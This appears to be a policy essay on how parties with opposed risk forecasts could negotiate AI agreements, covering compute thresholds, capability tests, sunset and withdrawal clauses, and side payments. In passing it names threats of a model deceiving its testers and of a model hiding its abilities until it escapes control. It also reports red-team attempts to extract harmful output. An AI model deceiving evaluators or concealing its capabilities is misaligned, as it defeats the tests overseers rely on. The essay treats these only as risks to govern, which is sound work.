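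The European Union's experience shows that parties can disagree even about which way to move a limit. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP when developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" make this necessary to reflect the state of the art. Someone worried about danger would read this as a reason to lower the threshold, since the same compute now produces a more capable model. But according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), France and Germany pushed to raise it to reduce the burden on local companies.

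Both readings make sense, because a compute limit can serve two purposes. If the limit is meant to cover only the most advanced models, it has to rise as those models use more compute. At fivefold growth a year, it would go from 10²⁵ to about 1.3 × 10²⁷ after three years. If the limit is meant to hold capability constant, it has to fall as efficiency improves. It would go from 10²⁵ to 3.7 × 10²³ over the same period if efficiency tripled each year. The results differ by a factor of more than 3,000, and the parties choose between the two purposes largely according to how dangerous they think AI is.

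The European Commission had not committed to either change by April 2026, although "tens of models" were expected to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the Commission's text of 27 July 2026.

Even so, parties can bargain over a numerical limit in ways they can't sensibly bargain over beliefs about risk. They can split the difference between two proposed limits, or accept a lower one in exchange for something else. Once they have signed, inspectors only have to establish whether a run exceeded the limit. The parties will argue about danger again when they revise the limit, and with efficiency improving this fast they would have to revise it often. Miotti's draft schedules a review at least once a year. The MIRI draft lets the head of the technical body change a limit immediately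 if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Either country could therefore keep the old limit by withholding approval, even though that limit becomes more permissive every year as efficiency improves.

### Letting compute decide who is tested

Compute and capability measures have different enough faults that it makes sense to combine them. Compute can be measured early and is hard to fake, but it is only loosely related to danger. Capability tests come later and are easier to distort, but they measure something closer to what the parties fear. An agreement could use a compute threshold to decide which models inspectors test, and the test results to decide what the company must do next.

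European law already uses both compute and capability measures. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, but the developer can contest this by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose such a risk (Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, sometimes after an alert from a panel of scientists. This can cover efficient models that a compute limit alone would miss.

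A combined measure makes a low compute threshold much easier for the optimist to accept. In the numerical example, the optimist expects to gain 0.95 units from the promise to act on a warning, so it would still sign if testing reduced its payoff by less than that. The pessimist can then ask for a threshold of, say, 10²³ FLOP without asking the optimist to give up every model above it, because most of those models would pass the test and work on them could continue.

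The parties then disagree mainly about the capability threshold. They should find it easier to agree on one for AI that can advise on weapons, as in Karnofsky's example, than for AI that can automate AI research.

Pessimists have a strong objection to relying on tests alone. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must stop development before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards they would also have to control how people use it, which requires more invasive measures. Their draft agreement therefore sets a ceiling on training compute that companies may not exceed whatever their test results, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. In a range below that ceiling, worrying test results can halt a training run.

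An optimist might accept the same structure with a much higher ceiling. If the lower threshold stays at 10²² FLOP and the ceiling is 10²⁷, companies could continue most of their current work under inspection, and the pessimist would have some protection against a model that deceives its testers. An optimist that does not need larger training runs soon would give up little, but a government that intends to build a far larger model within two years would treat the ceiling as an unconditional ban.

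## Setting the expiry date, the review and the way out

An optimist that would reject a permanent ceiling on training compute may accept the same ceiling for a year. If the optimist is right about the danger, no alarming evidence will appear that year and the restriction will end. The pessimist can sign too, because it thinks such evidence may well appear during the year and persuade the optimist to renew.

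An end date is most useful where an if-then obligation would start too late. Suppose that researchers need a year to run the test from the numerical example, and that in a dangerous world unrestricted development would cause the catastrophe before they finished. The parties then have to restrain development before they see the evidence. Suppose also that the safety measure is twenty years of restraint, and that each party loses half a unit a year, or 10 units in total. The parties agree to one year of restraint, and to the other nineteen only if the test produces a warning.

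| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the parties renew | 6.5% | 35% |
| Expected loss prevented | 1.6 | 32 |
| Cost of the first year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected cost of the other nineteen years | 0.62 | 3.33 |
| Expected gain from signing | +0.48 | +28.2 |

The optimist would lose 8 units by committing to all twenty years, but it gains from the one-year term because it puts the chance of release at 93.5%. The pessimist thinks renewal is more than five times as likely as the optimist does, and it loses less than 2 units compared with the permanent restriction it could not get.

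But the first term has to be short. The optimist puts the danger at 2%, so even complete protection is worth only 2 units to it. It would lose 2.5 units over a five-year term, so it would refuse one even if a perfect test followed. With the test in the example, it would accept a first term of at most about two years.

### What happens when a review ends in deadlock

The default rule determines which party has to persuade the other. The pessimist has to make the case if the restriction lapses unless both parties renew it, and the optimist does if it continues unless both agree to end it.

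At the end of the first year, renewing for the remaining nineteen years costs 9.5 units, so each party wants to renew if it estimates the danger at more than 9.5%. The table shows three possible test results. The weak warning comes from the poorer test, which gives false alarms in 30% of safe worlds.

| Test result | Optimist's estimate | Pessimist's estimate | Default: lapse | Default: continue |
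|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear warning | 25% | 91% | Both renew | Both renew |
| Weak warning | 5% | 64% | Deadlock, restraint ends | Deadlock, restraint continues |
| No warning | 0.4% | 12% | Deadlock, restraint ends | Deadlock, restraint continues |

If the warning is weak and the default is to lapse, the restriction ends even though the pessimist now thinks catastrophe is more likely than not. The pessimist expects to lose about 54 units because the optimist will not renew, while the optimist would lose only about 4 by renewing. The optimist can therefore demand a large payment for agreeing to renew.

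If the agreement continues by default, the pessimist can prolong it just by refusing to end it. In the example, the pessimist would refuse whatever the test showed, because its estimate of the risk is still 12% when the test gives no warning. The one-year term would in effect be a twenty-year term, and an optimist that foresaw this would not sign.

A more sensitive test could make the continuation default work. If the test caught 90% of dangers instead of 80%, a year without a warning would lower the pessimist's estimate to about 7%, and the pessimist would agree to release. Under this default, the test mainly needs to miss few dangers, because the absence of a warning has to reassure the pessimist. Few false alarms matter more under a lapse default, since the optimist has to find a warning convincing.

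Drafters can set a default for penalties as well as for restrictions. Under the Security Council's 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The sanctions returned in September 2025.

### Why so many treaties have an end date

End dates are common in international law. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied 234 agreements drawn at random from the United Nations Treaty Series and found that most have a limited term. She reports in *The Continent of International Law* that over 80% of the economic agreements set an end date, compared with just over half of the environmental ones. About half of security treaties have an end date, with an average term of five years, according to Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation*, which cites her work.

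Koremenos (2005) explains limited terms as a response to uncertainty. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* found that states choose such terms more often when the future is harder to predict and when the states are more averse to risk, and less often when the terms are burdensome. Her coders classed 60% of the sampled agreements as highly uncertain, meaning that later events could shift the gains between the parties or that nobody knew how the agreement would work in practice.

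Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that a limited term can make a promise more reliable. The 1962 coffee agreement divided exports among producing countries. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. A limited term gave all of them a reason to comply until the next negotiation. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the 1962 agreement to 30.8% in the 1983 agreement. Treaties without an end date may last because they require little. Koremenos's example is the convention against racial discrimination, a permanent treaty that arguably required less change than the coffee agreements.

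These findings support limited terms in an AI agreement, but they don't show that an end date can reconcile opposed forecasts. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos, 2001) models states that are unsure how an agreement will divide the gains and that learn from experience. The states also start with the same beliefs about what they don't know, according to a blogger's reading notes, *Barbara Koremenos. 2001. Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2011). Because an optimist and a pessimist start with different beliefs, each expects to win the argument at the review, which gives them a second motive for a short term.

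In the same model, renegotiation is worth less when the evidence is *noisy*, meaning that other causes can hide the agreement's effects. After a year of restraint without a disaster, the pessimist will credit the restraint and the optimist will say there was never any danger. The review will not narrow their disagreement unless they have planned a test that can distinguish between these explanations.

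### Seven ways to end a restriction

A relaxation condition is meant to release the parties only once the danger has passed, whereas an end date releases them regardless. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares ways of loosening a cap on training compute under a hypothetical agreement signed by the NATO countries and China. Finke also reviewed earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that set out criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. The treaties mostly set out what a state must do to leave early.

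Finke grades seven approaches on four criteria, which he ranks in the following order. *Accuracy* means that the condition captures whether the risks have really fallen, even when companies try to satisfy it only on paper or opponents of AI try to block it. *Preservation of sovereignty* means that a government can leave if it changes its mind. *Verifiability* means that everyone can tell when the parties have met the condition, and *precedent* means that similar terms have worked before.

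| Approach | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
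| Conditions specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

A fixed time limit scores low on accuracy, partly because companies that expect it to expire can use the wait to prepare a burst of development. A record free of incidents is only weak evidence of safety, because the restriction prevents the most dangerous models from being built. Someone who wanted to keep the restriction could also stage an incident. A global project would let governments slow down together, but if the restriction ends only once certain states have joined, any of them could prolong it by staying out.

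Progress in *preparedness*, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only approach that Finke grades high on accuracy, but it is hard to define. Governments could ask a council of experts to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, but then the council would be deciding the disputed probability. They could instead ask for solutions to specific problems, such as a model that skilled attackers cannot induce to produce harmful output. Finke describes an experiment in which no tester got harmful output on all ten test cases in a combined 3,000 hours of attempts. In an open contest, several people managed it within five days. Whether a model meets a relaxation condition based on such a test could therefore depend on who attacks it.

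Scher and colleagues want their halt to last until researchers solve the problem of controlling superintelligence, which could take decades. Finke quotes one of their proposed conditions, an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). An optimist would probably read this as a permanent ban, because researchers who now differ widely about the risk may not reach a consensus for a very long time.

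Finke recommends combining several approaches. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose relaxation conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. The parties would have to approve these conditions. If they hadn't agreed after five years, they could extend the agreement for another two or end it. Any party could withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

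Finke modelled the delay on the Vienna Convention for the ozone layer, in which states committed to research before they knew what limits they needed. Because AI develops much faster, he would impose the restrictions from the start and leave only the conditions for loosening them to be decided later. He would require the parties' approval to keep those conditions from being too lax or too strict, since he expects some signatories to worry more than others.

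### When one signatory doubts the danger

Finke assumes that the signatories all regard AI much as governments regarded nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they have similar views of its economic benefits. He reasons that states willing to negotiate such an agreement would probably share this conviction. An optimist might instead negotiate to restrain a rival, for instance, or because the pessimist is paying it.

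By Finke's reasoning, a state that worries less about the risk cares more about sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. A fixed time limit does best on those three taken together, so such a state would prefer it, even though Finke considers it inaccurate. The state would still want the limit to be accurate enough not to outlast the danger, because a restriction that lasts too long would deprive it of AI's benefits.

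The five-year deadline gives both parties a reason to settle the relaxation conditions in time only if both fear an unrestricted race. Under Finke's plan, extending the restriction requires agreement, so a deadlock appears to end it. An optimist who doesn't fear a race can therefore reject every proposal and wait. To counter this, the parties could agree when they sign on provisional conditions that would apply unless both approved better ones.

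Five years is probably too long for this optimist. In the numerical example, the optimist refuses any first term much longer than two years unless the pessimist offers something in return or the optimist can leave early.

### Leaving before the end

A withdrawal clause gives the optimist a second way out. The average agreement in Koremenos's sample has such a clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not leave a treaty that has no provision on withdrawal or termination, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it.

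Finke wants the clause mainly because a country outside the agreement might catch up. He imagines an outsider that obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction so far took about four months, so signatories with four months' notice could free themselves in time to stay ahead. If no outsider could build frontier AI, he would leave the clause out. Scher and colleagues give some reason to keep it, since they think that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

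But it is hard to limit the clause to that case, because the state that wants to leave usually decides whether an event is extraordinary. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 2003, and many members still don't recognise the withdrawal. An optimist that can tolerate some diplomatic embarrassment could leave an AI agreement in the same way.

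This makes signing much safer for the optimist. It loses half a unit for each year of restraint, or about 0.17 units over four months, so it could accept a continuation default without fear of being bound for twenty years. The pessimist gets less, because it can count on only four months of protection.

A longer notice period would make opportunistic withdrawal less attractive. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the theory that exit clauses encourage states to join by insuring them against changed circumstances, while long notice discourages them from leaving suddenly to gain an advantage. Finke's four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Allison Nau examined. The parties could require four months' notice if inspectors confirm that an outsider is catching up, and a year's notice if a government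 has simply changed its mind. Inspections should continue throughout the notice period, because otherwise a state could use that time to start the training run that the agreement forbids.

### What became of temporary measures

An end date reassures an optimistic party only if that party expects the restriction to end, and some well-known temporary measures have lasted. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. It promised to assess the effects by 1990 and to consider new limits. Its scientists developed a method for calculating sustainable catches, which the Commission accepted in 1994 but never used. The moratorium is still in force. Raising the limits takes three-quarters of the votes, so a minority of members can keep it in place. Norway, which had formally objected, resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan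 left the whaling convention in 2019 to do the same.

Radioactive waste followed a similar path. In 1983 the members of the London Convention, which governs dumping at sea, called for a two-year halt to dumping low-level waste while scientists reviewed its safety. In 1985 they extended the halt without an end date and asked for further studies, including on whether anyone could prove that dumping would do no harm. The burden of proof had passed to the countries that wanted to resume dumping. The members banned the dumping in 1993.

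The NPT had an end date because America's allies feared a permanent commitment. As Onderco recounts, the first American and Soviet drafts had no time limit. Italy's delegate compared this to locking future generations in an "iron corset" that might burst, and Germany wanted a term of five to ten years. The allies got a term of 25 years, after which a conference had to decide by majority vote whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Letting it expire was not an option, and in 1995 the conference made it permanent. By then the allies had dropped their opposition, partly because the United States had given them military assistance and security guarantees.

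An optimist who knew this history might conclude that restrictions with sunset clauses do not expire. In the numerical example, the optimist gains 0.48 units if the one-year term works as promised and loses 8 if the restriction stays whatever the test shows. It refuses to sign if it puts the chance of the second outcome at more than about 6%.

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia shows that end dates can also hold. It limited each side's deployed strategic nuclear weapons for ten years from 2011 and allowed an extension of no more than five. The two governments used the full extension in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, alleging American violations, and the treaty ran out in February 2026 without a successor. (The Washington Naval Treaty also ended on the earliest date it allowed, in December 1936, after Japan gave two years' notice.)

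The voting rules explain much of the difference. Under the whaling rules, a minority can keep the restriction in place. Under the London Convention, a majority could extend the halt even if countries that wanted to dump objected, and under the NPT, a majority could make the obligation permanent. New START could continue only if both governments consented. These few cases are not a representative sample, but they suggest that an optimist should pay more attention to who has to agree to continue a restriction than to whether it is called "temporary".

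A rule that protects the optimist exposes the pessimist to the risk that the restriction will lapse during a dispute about something else, as happened with New START. In the example, the pessimist should accept that risk if the alternative is no deal. It loses half a unit from a year of restraint, and it would gain by signing even if it thought the chance of an automatic lapse was well over 90%.

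### How often to review an AI agreement

The review and expiry schedules of older treaties are too slow for AI. If the length of task AI models can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, doubled every four months, it would double fifteen times in five years. If models could do one-hour tasks when an agreement was signed, models five years later could do tasks of about 33,000 hours, or some sixteen years of full-time work. The table compares this with a pace half as fast.

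| Time between reviews | Growth if length doubles every 4 months | Growth if length doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2× | 1.4× |
| 1 year | 8× | 2.8× |
| 2 years | 64× | 8× |
| 5 years | about 33,000× | about 180× |

A trend extended that far is unreliable, and a cap on compute would presumably slow it. But Finke expects better algorithms and data to keep improving models under the cap, so even the growth in the slower column is a reason not to wait five years. His two-year extension would add another six doublings at the faster pace.

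At that pace, even if the parties met every year, they would face models able to do tasks eight times as long as those they last considered. They could instead call a review whenever the measured task length has quadrupled, or after a year if that comes sooner. They would then meet about every eight months at the faster pace and every year at the slower one, so an optimist that expects progress to stall would also expect fewer meetings.

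More frequent reviews are dangerous for the pessimist if each one can end the agreement. Suppose an unrelated quarrel has a 10% chance of wrecking any given renewal. An agreement that needs renewing every year faces five renewals in five years and has a 59% chance of surviving them all. If it needs renewing every four months, it faces fifteen, and the chance falls to 21%.

The parties can avoid this by separating the review from the expiry date. Inspectors and technical staff could meet every few months to update tests and thresholds, while the agreement came up for renewal every year or two, about as long as the optimist in the example will commit. If a technical review ended in deadlock, the existing terms would continue. For a compute limit, those terms should include a scheduled annual reduction to offset better training methods. Otherwise an optimist that wanted a looser limit could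 get one by blocking each review.

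## Paying the party that sees little risk

Triggers, end dates and reviews reduce how much an optimist expects to give up. They help much less if catastrophe is likely to come without warning, because the parties then have to restrain themselves before there is any evidence of danger. An optimist won't agree to that without a side payment from the pessimist.

### When a payment is worth making

Suppose the test in the numerical example catches only 30% of dangers instead of 80%, and still gives false alarms in 5% of safe worlds. The table compares the conditional promise based on this test with an unconditional promise to take the safety measure now.

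| Expected gain | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional promise | +0.05 | +10.5 |
| Unconditional promise | −8 | +30 |
| Change from moving to the unconditional promise | −8.05 | +19.5 |

If the pessimist pays the optimist between 8.05 and 19.5 units for an unconditional promise, both do better, by their own forecasts, than they would with the conditional promise. At 13.8 units, about halfway, each gains roughly 5.7 units more.

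With the original test, no such payment exists, because the optimist would lose 8.95 units by giving up the conditional promise and the pessimist would gain only 1.5. A payment becomes possible when the test catches less than about 60% of dangers. Negotiators should therefore use triggers for dangers that are likely to give a warning, such as a model's ability to coach amateurs in making weapons, which testers can check before release. Payment suits dangers that may give no warning, such as a model that hides its abilities until it has escaped control.

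A smaller payment can persuade the optimist to accept a more sensitive trigger. In the earlier comparison, the optimist refused the early trigger because of its false alarms. Switching from the original test to the early trigger would leave the optimist about 2.2 units worse off and the pessimist 3.9 units better off, so both would gain if the pessimist paid the optimist 3 units. The pessimist would then have 29.4 units, almost as much as if the optimist had made the unconditional promise without payment.

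These sums assume that a payment is worth as much to the optimist as it costs the pessimist. That is roughly true of money, but technology and market access may be worth far more or less to the recipient than to the giver.

### Paying only if the danger was absent

The pessimist can get the same restraint for less by promising to pay later, and only if there turns out to have been no danger. The optimist puts the chance of that payment at 98%, while the pessimist puts it at 60%. A promise of 8.2 units is therefore worth 8.05 to the optimist, which is just enough, while the pessimist expects to pay about 4.9. If there was no danger, the optimist will have given up 10 units for nothing, and the payment makes up for most of that.

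It is hard to prove that the danger was absent, because a lack of incidents while the safety measure was in force doesn't prove it. The parties would have to specify some later evidence, such as an experiment in a sealed facility on the kind of model that the measure had kept out of use.

Paying later can save the pessimist money even if the evidence is imperfect. Suppose judges would declare the danger absent in 90% of safe worlds and, by mistake, in 30% of dangerous ones. The pessimist would have to promise about 9.1 units, due only if the judges declare the danger absent. Its expected cost would be 6.0, which is less than the 8.05 it would pay at the start. The saving would disappear if the judges were equally likely to declare the danger absent in safe and dangerous worlds. The pessimist would also have a reason to dispute a finding that requires it to pay, so a third party should hold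 the money and appoint the judges.

### The end-of-the-world bet

Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky have made a bet with a similar structure. In January 2017 Caplan, an economist who doubts that AI will wipe out humanity, paid $100 to Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who expects that it will. Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

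An ordinary bet would be useless to Yudkowsky, because if he is right nobody will be left to pay or collect. Caplan therefore paid first, in effect lending Yudkowsky money at about 5.5% a year above inflation, with no repayment if the world ends. If both men could otherwise earn 2% a year above inflation, the bet favours Caplan when the chance of catastrophe by 2030 is below about 35%, and Yudkowsky when it is higher.

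In the safety agreement, the optimist accepts restraint at the start instead of paying cash, and is paid later if the world proves safe. A payment to the pessimist after a catastrophe would be worthless, just as an ordinary bet is to Yudkowsky.

Such bets can also grow far beyond what the agreement needs. Each unit that the pessimist promises to pay in a safe world is worth 0.98 to the optimist, while the pessimist expects it to cost 0.60. If the optimist bought more of these promises at 0.8 units each, both would expect to gain from every one, so this calculation sets no limit on how many they would trade.

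Hernández Santibánez and Mastrolia (2018), in *Contract theory in a VUCA world*, prove an extreme version of this. An employer and a worker disagree about how much a project's results will fluctuate, and each plans for the worst case they consider possible. If the worker rules out every case the employer considers possible, the employer can offer an acceptable salary in the cases the worker believes in and demand any sum from the worker in the others, so she forecasts unlimited profit. Hernández Santibánez and Mastrolia call this unrealistic, because an employer should not hire someone with a completely different view of the market.

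The optimist and the pessimist both accept that the world could be safe or dangerous, so fear of a large loss would keep the stakes finite. They still need a cap, because a government that had staked more than it could afford would be tempted to default or to put pressure on the judges. In the example, 10 units would be a sensible cap because it fully compensates the optimist for an unnecessary measure. The optimist would value this promise at 9.8 units, and the pessimist would expect it to cost 6.

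### When to hand over the money

A side payment gives both parties a new way to cheat. The recipient may take the money and do nothing, or the payer may withhold the money after the recipient has done the work. *Financial Transfers and Climate Cooperation* (Kerr, Lippert and Lou, 2019) compares several ways to time payments to countries that gain little from cutting emissions. In its model, each country first invests in green technology and then decides how much to emit, and other countries observe its emissions only after a delay.

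Payers who can't commit in advance face a tradeoff over when to pay. Paying after the recipient has invested, but before anyone knows its emissions, makes cooperation possible in the widest range of cases. Paying only once emissions turn out to be low requires the smallest payments, but it can fail where the recipient would be tempted to invest too little.

The payers can avoid the tradeoff by giving the money in advance to a trusted third party, which releases it once the results are in. They have already parted with the money, so they are willing to pay as much as they would up front, while the recipient accepts the smaller sum it would accept if paid for results. The ranking of the methods also holds when countries measure emissions imperfectly.

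In an AI agreement, building secure data centres and admitting inspectors would correspond to the investment, and a year of training runs below the limit would be the result. The third party could release money each year after inspectors confirmed that the recipient had complied. This condition concerns only the recipient's conduct, so the parties can apply it without deciding whether AI was ever dangerous. (A deposit that a party forfeits for breach works in the opposite direction, since the party bound by the obligation puts up the money.)

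### What earlier treaties paid for

The best-known fund of this kind is the Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India did not join the treaty at first. In 1990 its members agreed to create the fund, through which richer countries pay the *incremental costs* of compliance, meaning the extra expense of replacing the chemicals. They budgeted $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

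This supports the idea that payment can bring in reluctant states, though their objections were more about the expense and who had caused the problem than about the science. The costs were also fairly easy to calculate. An accountant can estimate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory more confidently than anyone can estimate what a state loses by delaying a powerful AI model for two years.

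The NPT offered technology instead of money. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the treaty promised them the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful nuclear energy. Many of them have since complained that suppliers' export controls fall short of that promise. But suppliers had reason to be cautious after 1974, when India, which never joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. A payment that closely resembles the forbidden technology can do more to help the recipient build it.

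A leader can reduce this problem by sharing other discoveries. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a technology race in which the laggard receives such discoveries in return for agreeing not to pursue one dangerous technology. This pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side loses by ending it. But when the rewards for coming first are high, it works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large.

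An AI leader could similarly share medical or scientific tools with states that give up the largest training runs. Goldstein and Salib (2025) go further in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, proposing that the United States and China jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. Both countries would then share the benefits of a discovery, no matter who made it. A joint laboratory would also concentrate the danger in one place, so it would still need limits on what it may build.

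### Chips as a payment to China

American AI chips are the most obvious thing Washington could offer Beijing. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse licences to sell China chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 and began reviewing applications case by case (Mondaq, *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem*, 2026). Esposito and Sergi describe the main conditions in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (2026). An independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States, shipments to China may not exceed half of domestic sales, and the US Treasury collects a 25% tariff.

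None of these conditions requires China to restrain its own AI development. When Trump announced the change in December 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that he didn't seem to have received anything from China in return. He had won a trade truce that October without offering chips. Once a government has made a concession, it can't trade it for a safety measure unless it threatens to take the concession back.

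The value of chips to Beijing is also uncertain. According to Esposito and Sergi, Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, but their government has indicated that it will approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances. The research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026 (*Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit*, The Korea Times, 2026). Chips may therefore appeal more to Chinese companies than to the government that would sign the treaty.

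Rented computing may be a better incentive to offer China than chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that almost a third of China's advanced compute would come from overseas data centres by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The American rule of November 2026 limits how much computing Chinese companies can rent, as ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* explains. Washington could offer to relax that limit in return for inspections and tighten it again if the inspections stopped, whereas it can't take back chips that are already in China.

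But chips and computing also help the recipient train the large models that a treaty would restrict. The payer could keep both in monitored data centres. It could also use the formula in AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, which ties the quality of exported chips to what China can make itself, so that the United States keeps a fixed lead in computing. That would reassure the United States about China, but a pessimist worried about losing control of AI would still want limits on how both countries used the chips.

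For now, the US and Chinese governments treat chips and AI safety separately. The Korea Times reported that at the September summit the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said Washington had taken export controls with a national security purpose "off the table". In November the administration issued its new rule hours before Bessent left for Asia, where he was to discuss AI safety with Chinese officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group presents a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them strictly, but considers a path in between more likely.

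### Adding a threat to the offer

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that to get a mutual deal, the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's access. On this view, the obstacle is China's position in the race, which could keep it from signing even if it took the danger seriously.

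A threat reduces the payment the pessimist has to offer. If the optimist would lose access worth 5 units by refusing, it needs only 3.05 units, instead of 8.05, to accept the unconditional promise. But the threat must depend on whether the optimist accepts. A restriction that stays in place whether or not China signs gives China no reason to sign, so the November rule can help only if Washington is willing to lift part of it for a deal.

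Carrying out a threat may also hurt the pessimist, because the other party can retaliate. China can restrict exports of rare earths, which are used in missiles and drones, and American data centres depend on many Chinese components, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. On 24 November China extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, but a researcher at its commerce ministry told The Straits Times that China still had "many options".

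A threat could also harden China's suspicion of the agreement. In Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Chinese commentators describe American calls for a slowdown as a way to contain China. Telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says in the article that American companies all want others to slow down while they keep running. An offer that binds both countries to the same limit would answer his objection better than a threat alone.

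### Payments between companies

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a *stop-and-assist* pledge. OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and help it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. According to the charter, this might apply when the other project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would get nothing in return, and it could always avoid helping by deciding that the other project doesn't share its values.

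Offering a company a share of the leader's profits would make stopping more attractive. Suppose the winner of a race between two companies earns 100 units. A company that puts its chance of winning at 30% should accept anything over 30 units to stop, ignoring what it saves by stopping. But if each company puts its chance at 60%, they want 120 units between them, and no division will satisfy both. Companies can therefore fail to reach a deal because they are optimistic about winning, even if they agree about the danger.

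AI companies can also share profits with parties outside the industry. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a *windfall clause*, under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits they later earn. A company that thinks such profits unlikely can sign at little expected cost. The money could reward states that have no leading AI companies for supporting an agreement and refusing to host companies that evade it.

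Competition law limits such payments. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013) the US Supreme Court held that a drug company can violate antitrust law by paying a rival to keep a cheaper version of its drug off the market. A payment to delay a competing AI model looks similar. European law prohibits companies from agreeing to limit "technical development", with exceptions for agreements that benefit consumers. Companies would face much less legal risk if a government ordered the delay or if legislation exempted the agreement.

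### Whether payment weakens voluntary effort

The prospect of payment may discourage parties from contributing without it. Hoel and Schneider (1997), in *Incentives to Participate in an International Environmental Agreement*, model countries that are identical except for what they suffer by staying out of an agreement, such as disapproval or exclusion from trade deals. The members pay each outsider just enough to compensate it for cutting emissions. Because members share the cost of these payments, joining becomes less attractive, and fewer countries usually join. The outsiders pollute less than they would without payments, but if enough countries stay out, total emissions can be higher.

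In *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge (2008) reply that this result depends critically on how the model treats the cost of staying out. Their model has two types of country and doesn't assume that any country has committed itself beforehand. If the types differ only in the cost of cutting emissions, payments add little cooperation. If they differ in how much pollution harms them, payments add more cooperation the larger the difference is, and one or two badly affected countries make the payments.

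The optimist and the pessimist resemble this more favourable case. They bear the same cost, but without the measure the optimist expects a loss of 2 units and the pessimist a loss of 40. Unlike a low-lying country's exposure to the sea, though, this difference comes from their beliefs, so new evidence could remove it.

In *Side-payments*, Håkon Sælen simulates climate clubs that start with one or two enthusiastic countries and pay others to join. He uses data on national income, emissions, population and vulnerability to climate change. The clubs grow to cover a substantial share of global emissions if the worldwide benefits of cutting emissions are at least about three times the costs. They grow larger if new members help to pay, and somewhat smaller if the rules forbid payments from poorer countries to richer ones. The payments total tens to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

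Sælen intends these as thought experiments, not forecasts, and the model assumes that members keep their promises. Real climate clubs had achieved little beyond discussion when he wrote. For AI, the parties also dispute the ratio. In the example, the pessimist expects the measure to return 4 units for each unit spent, while the optimist expects 0.2.

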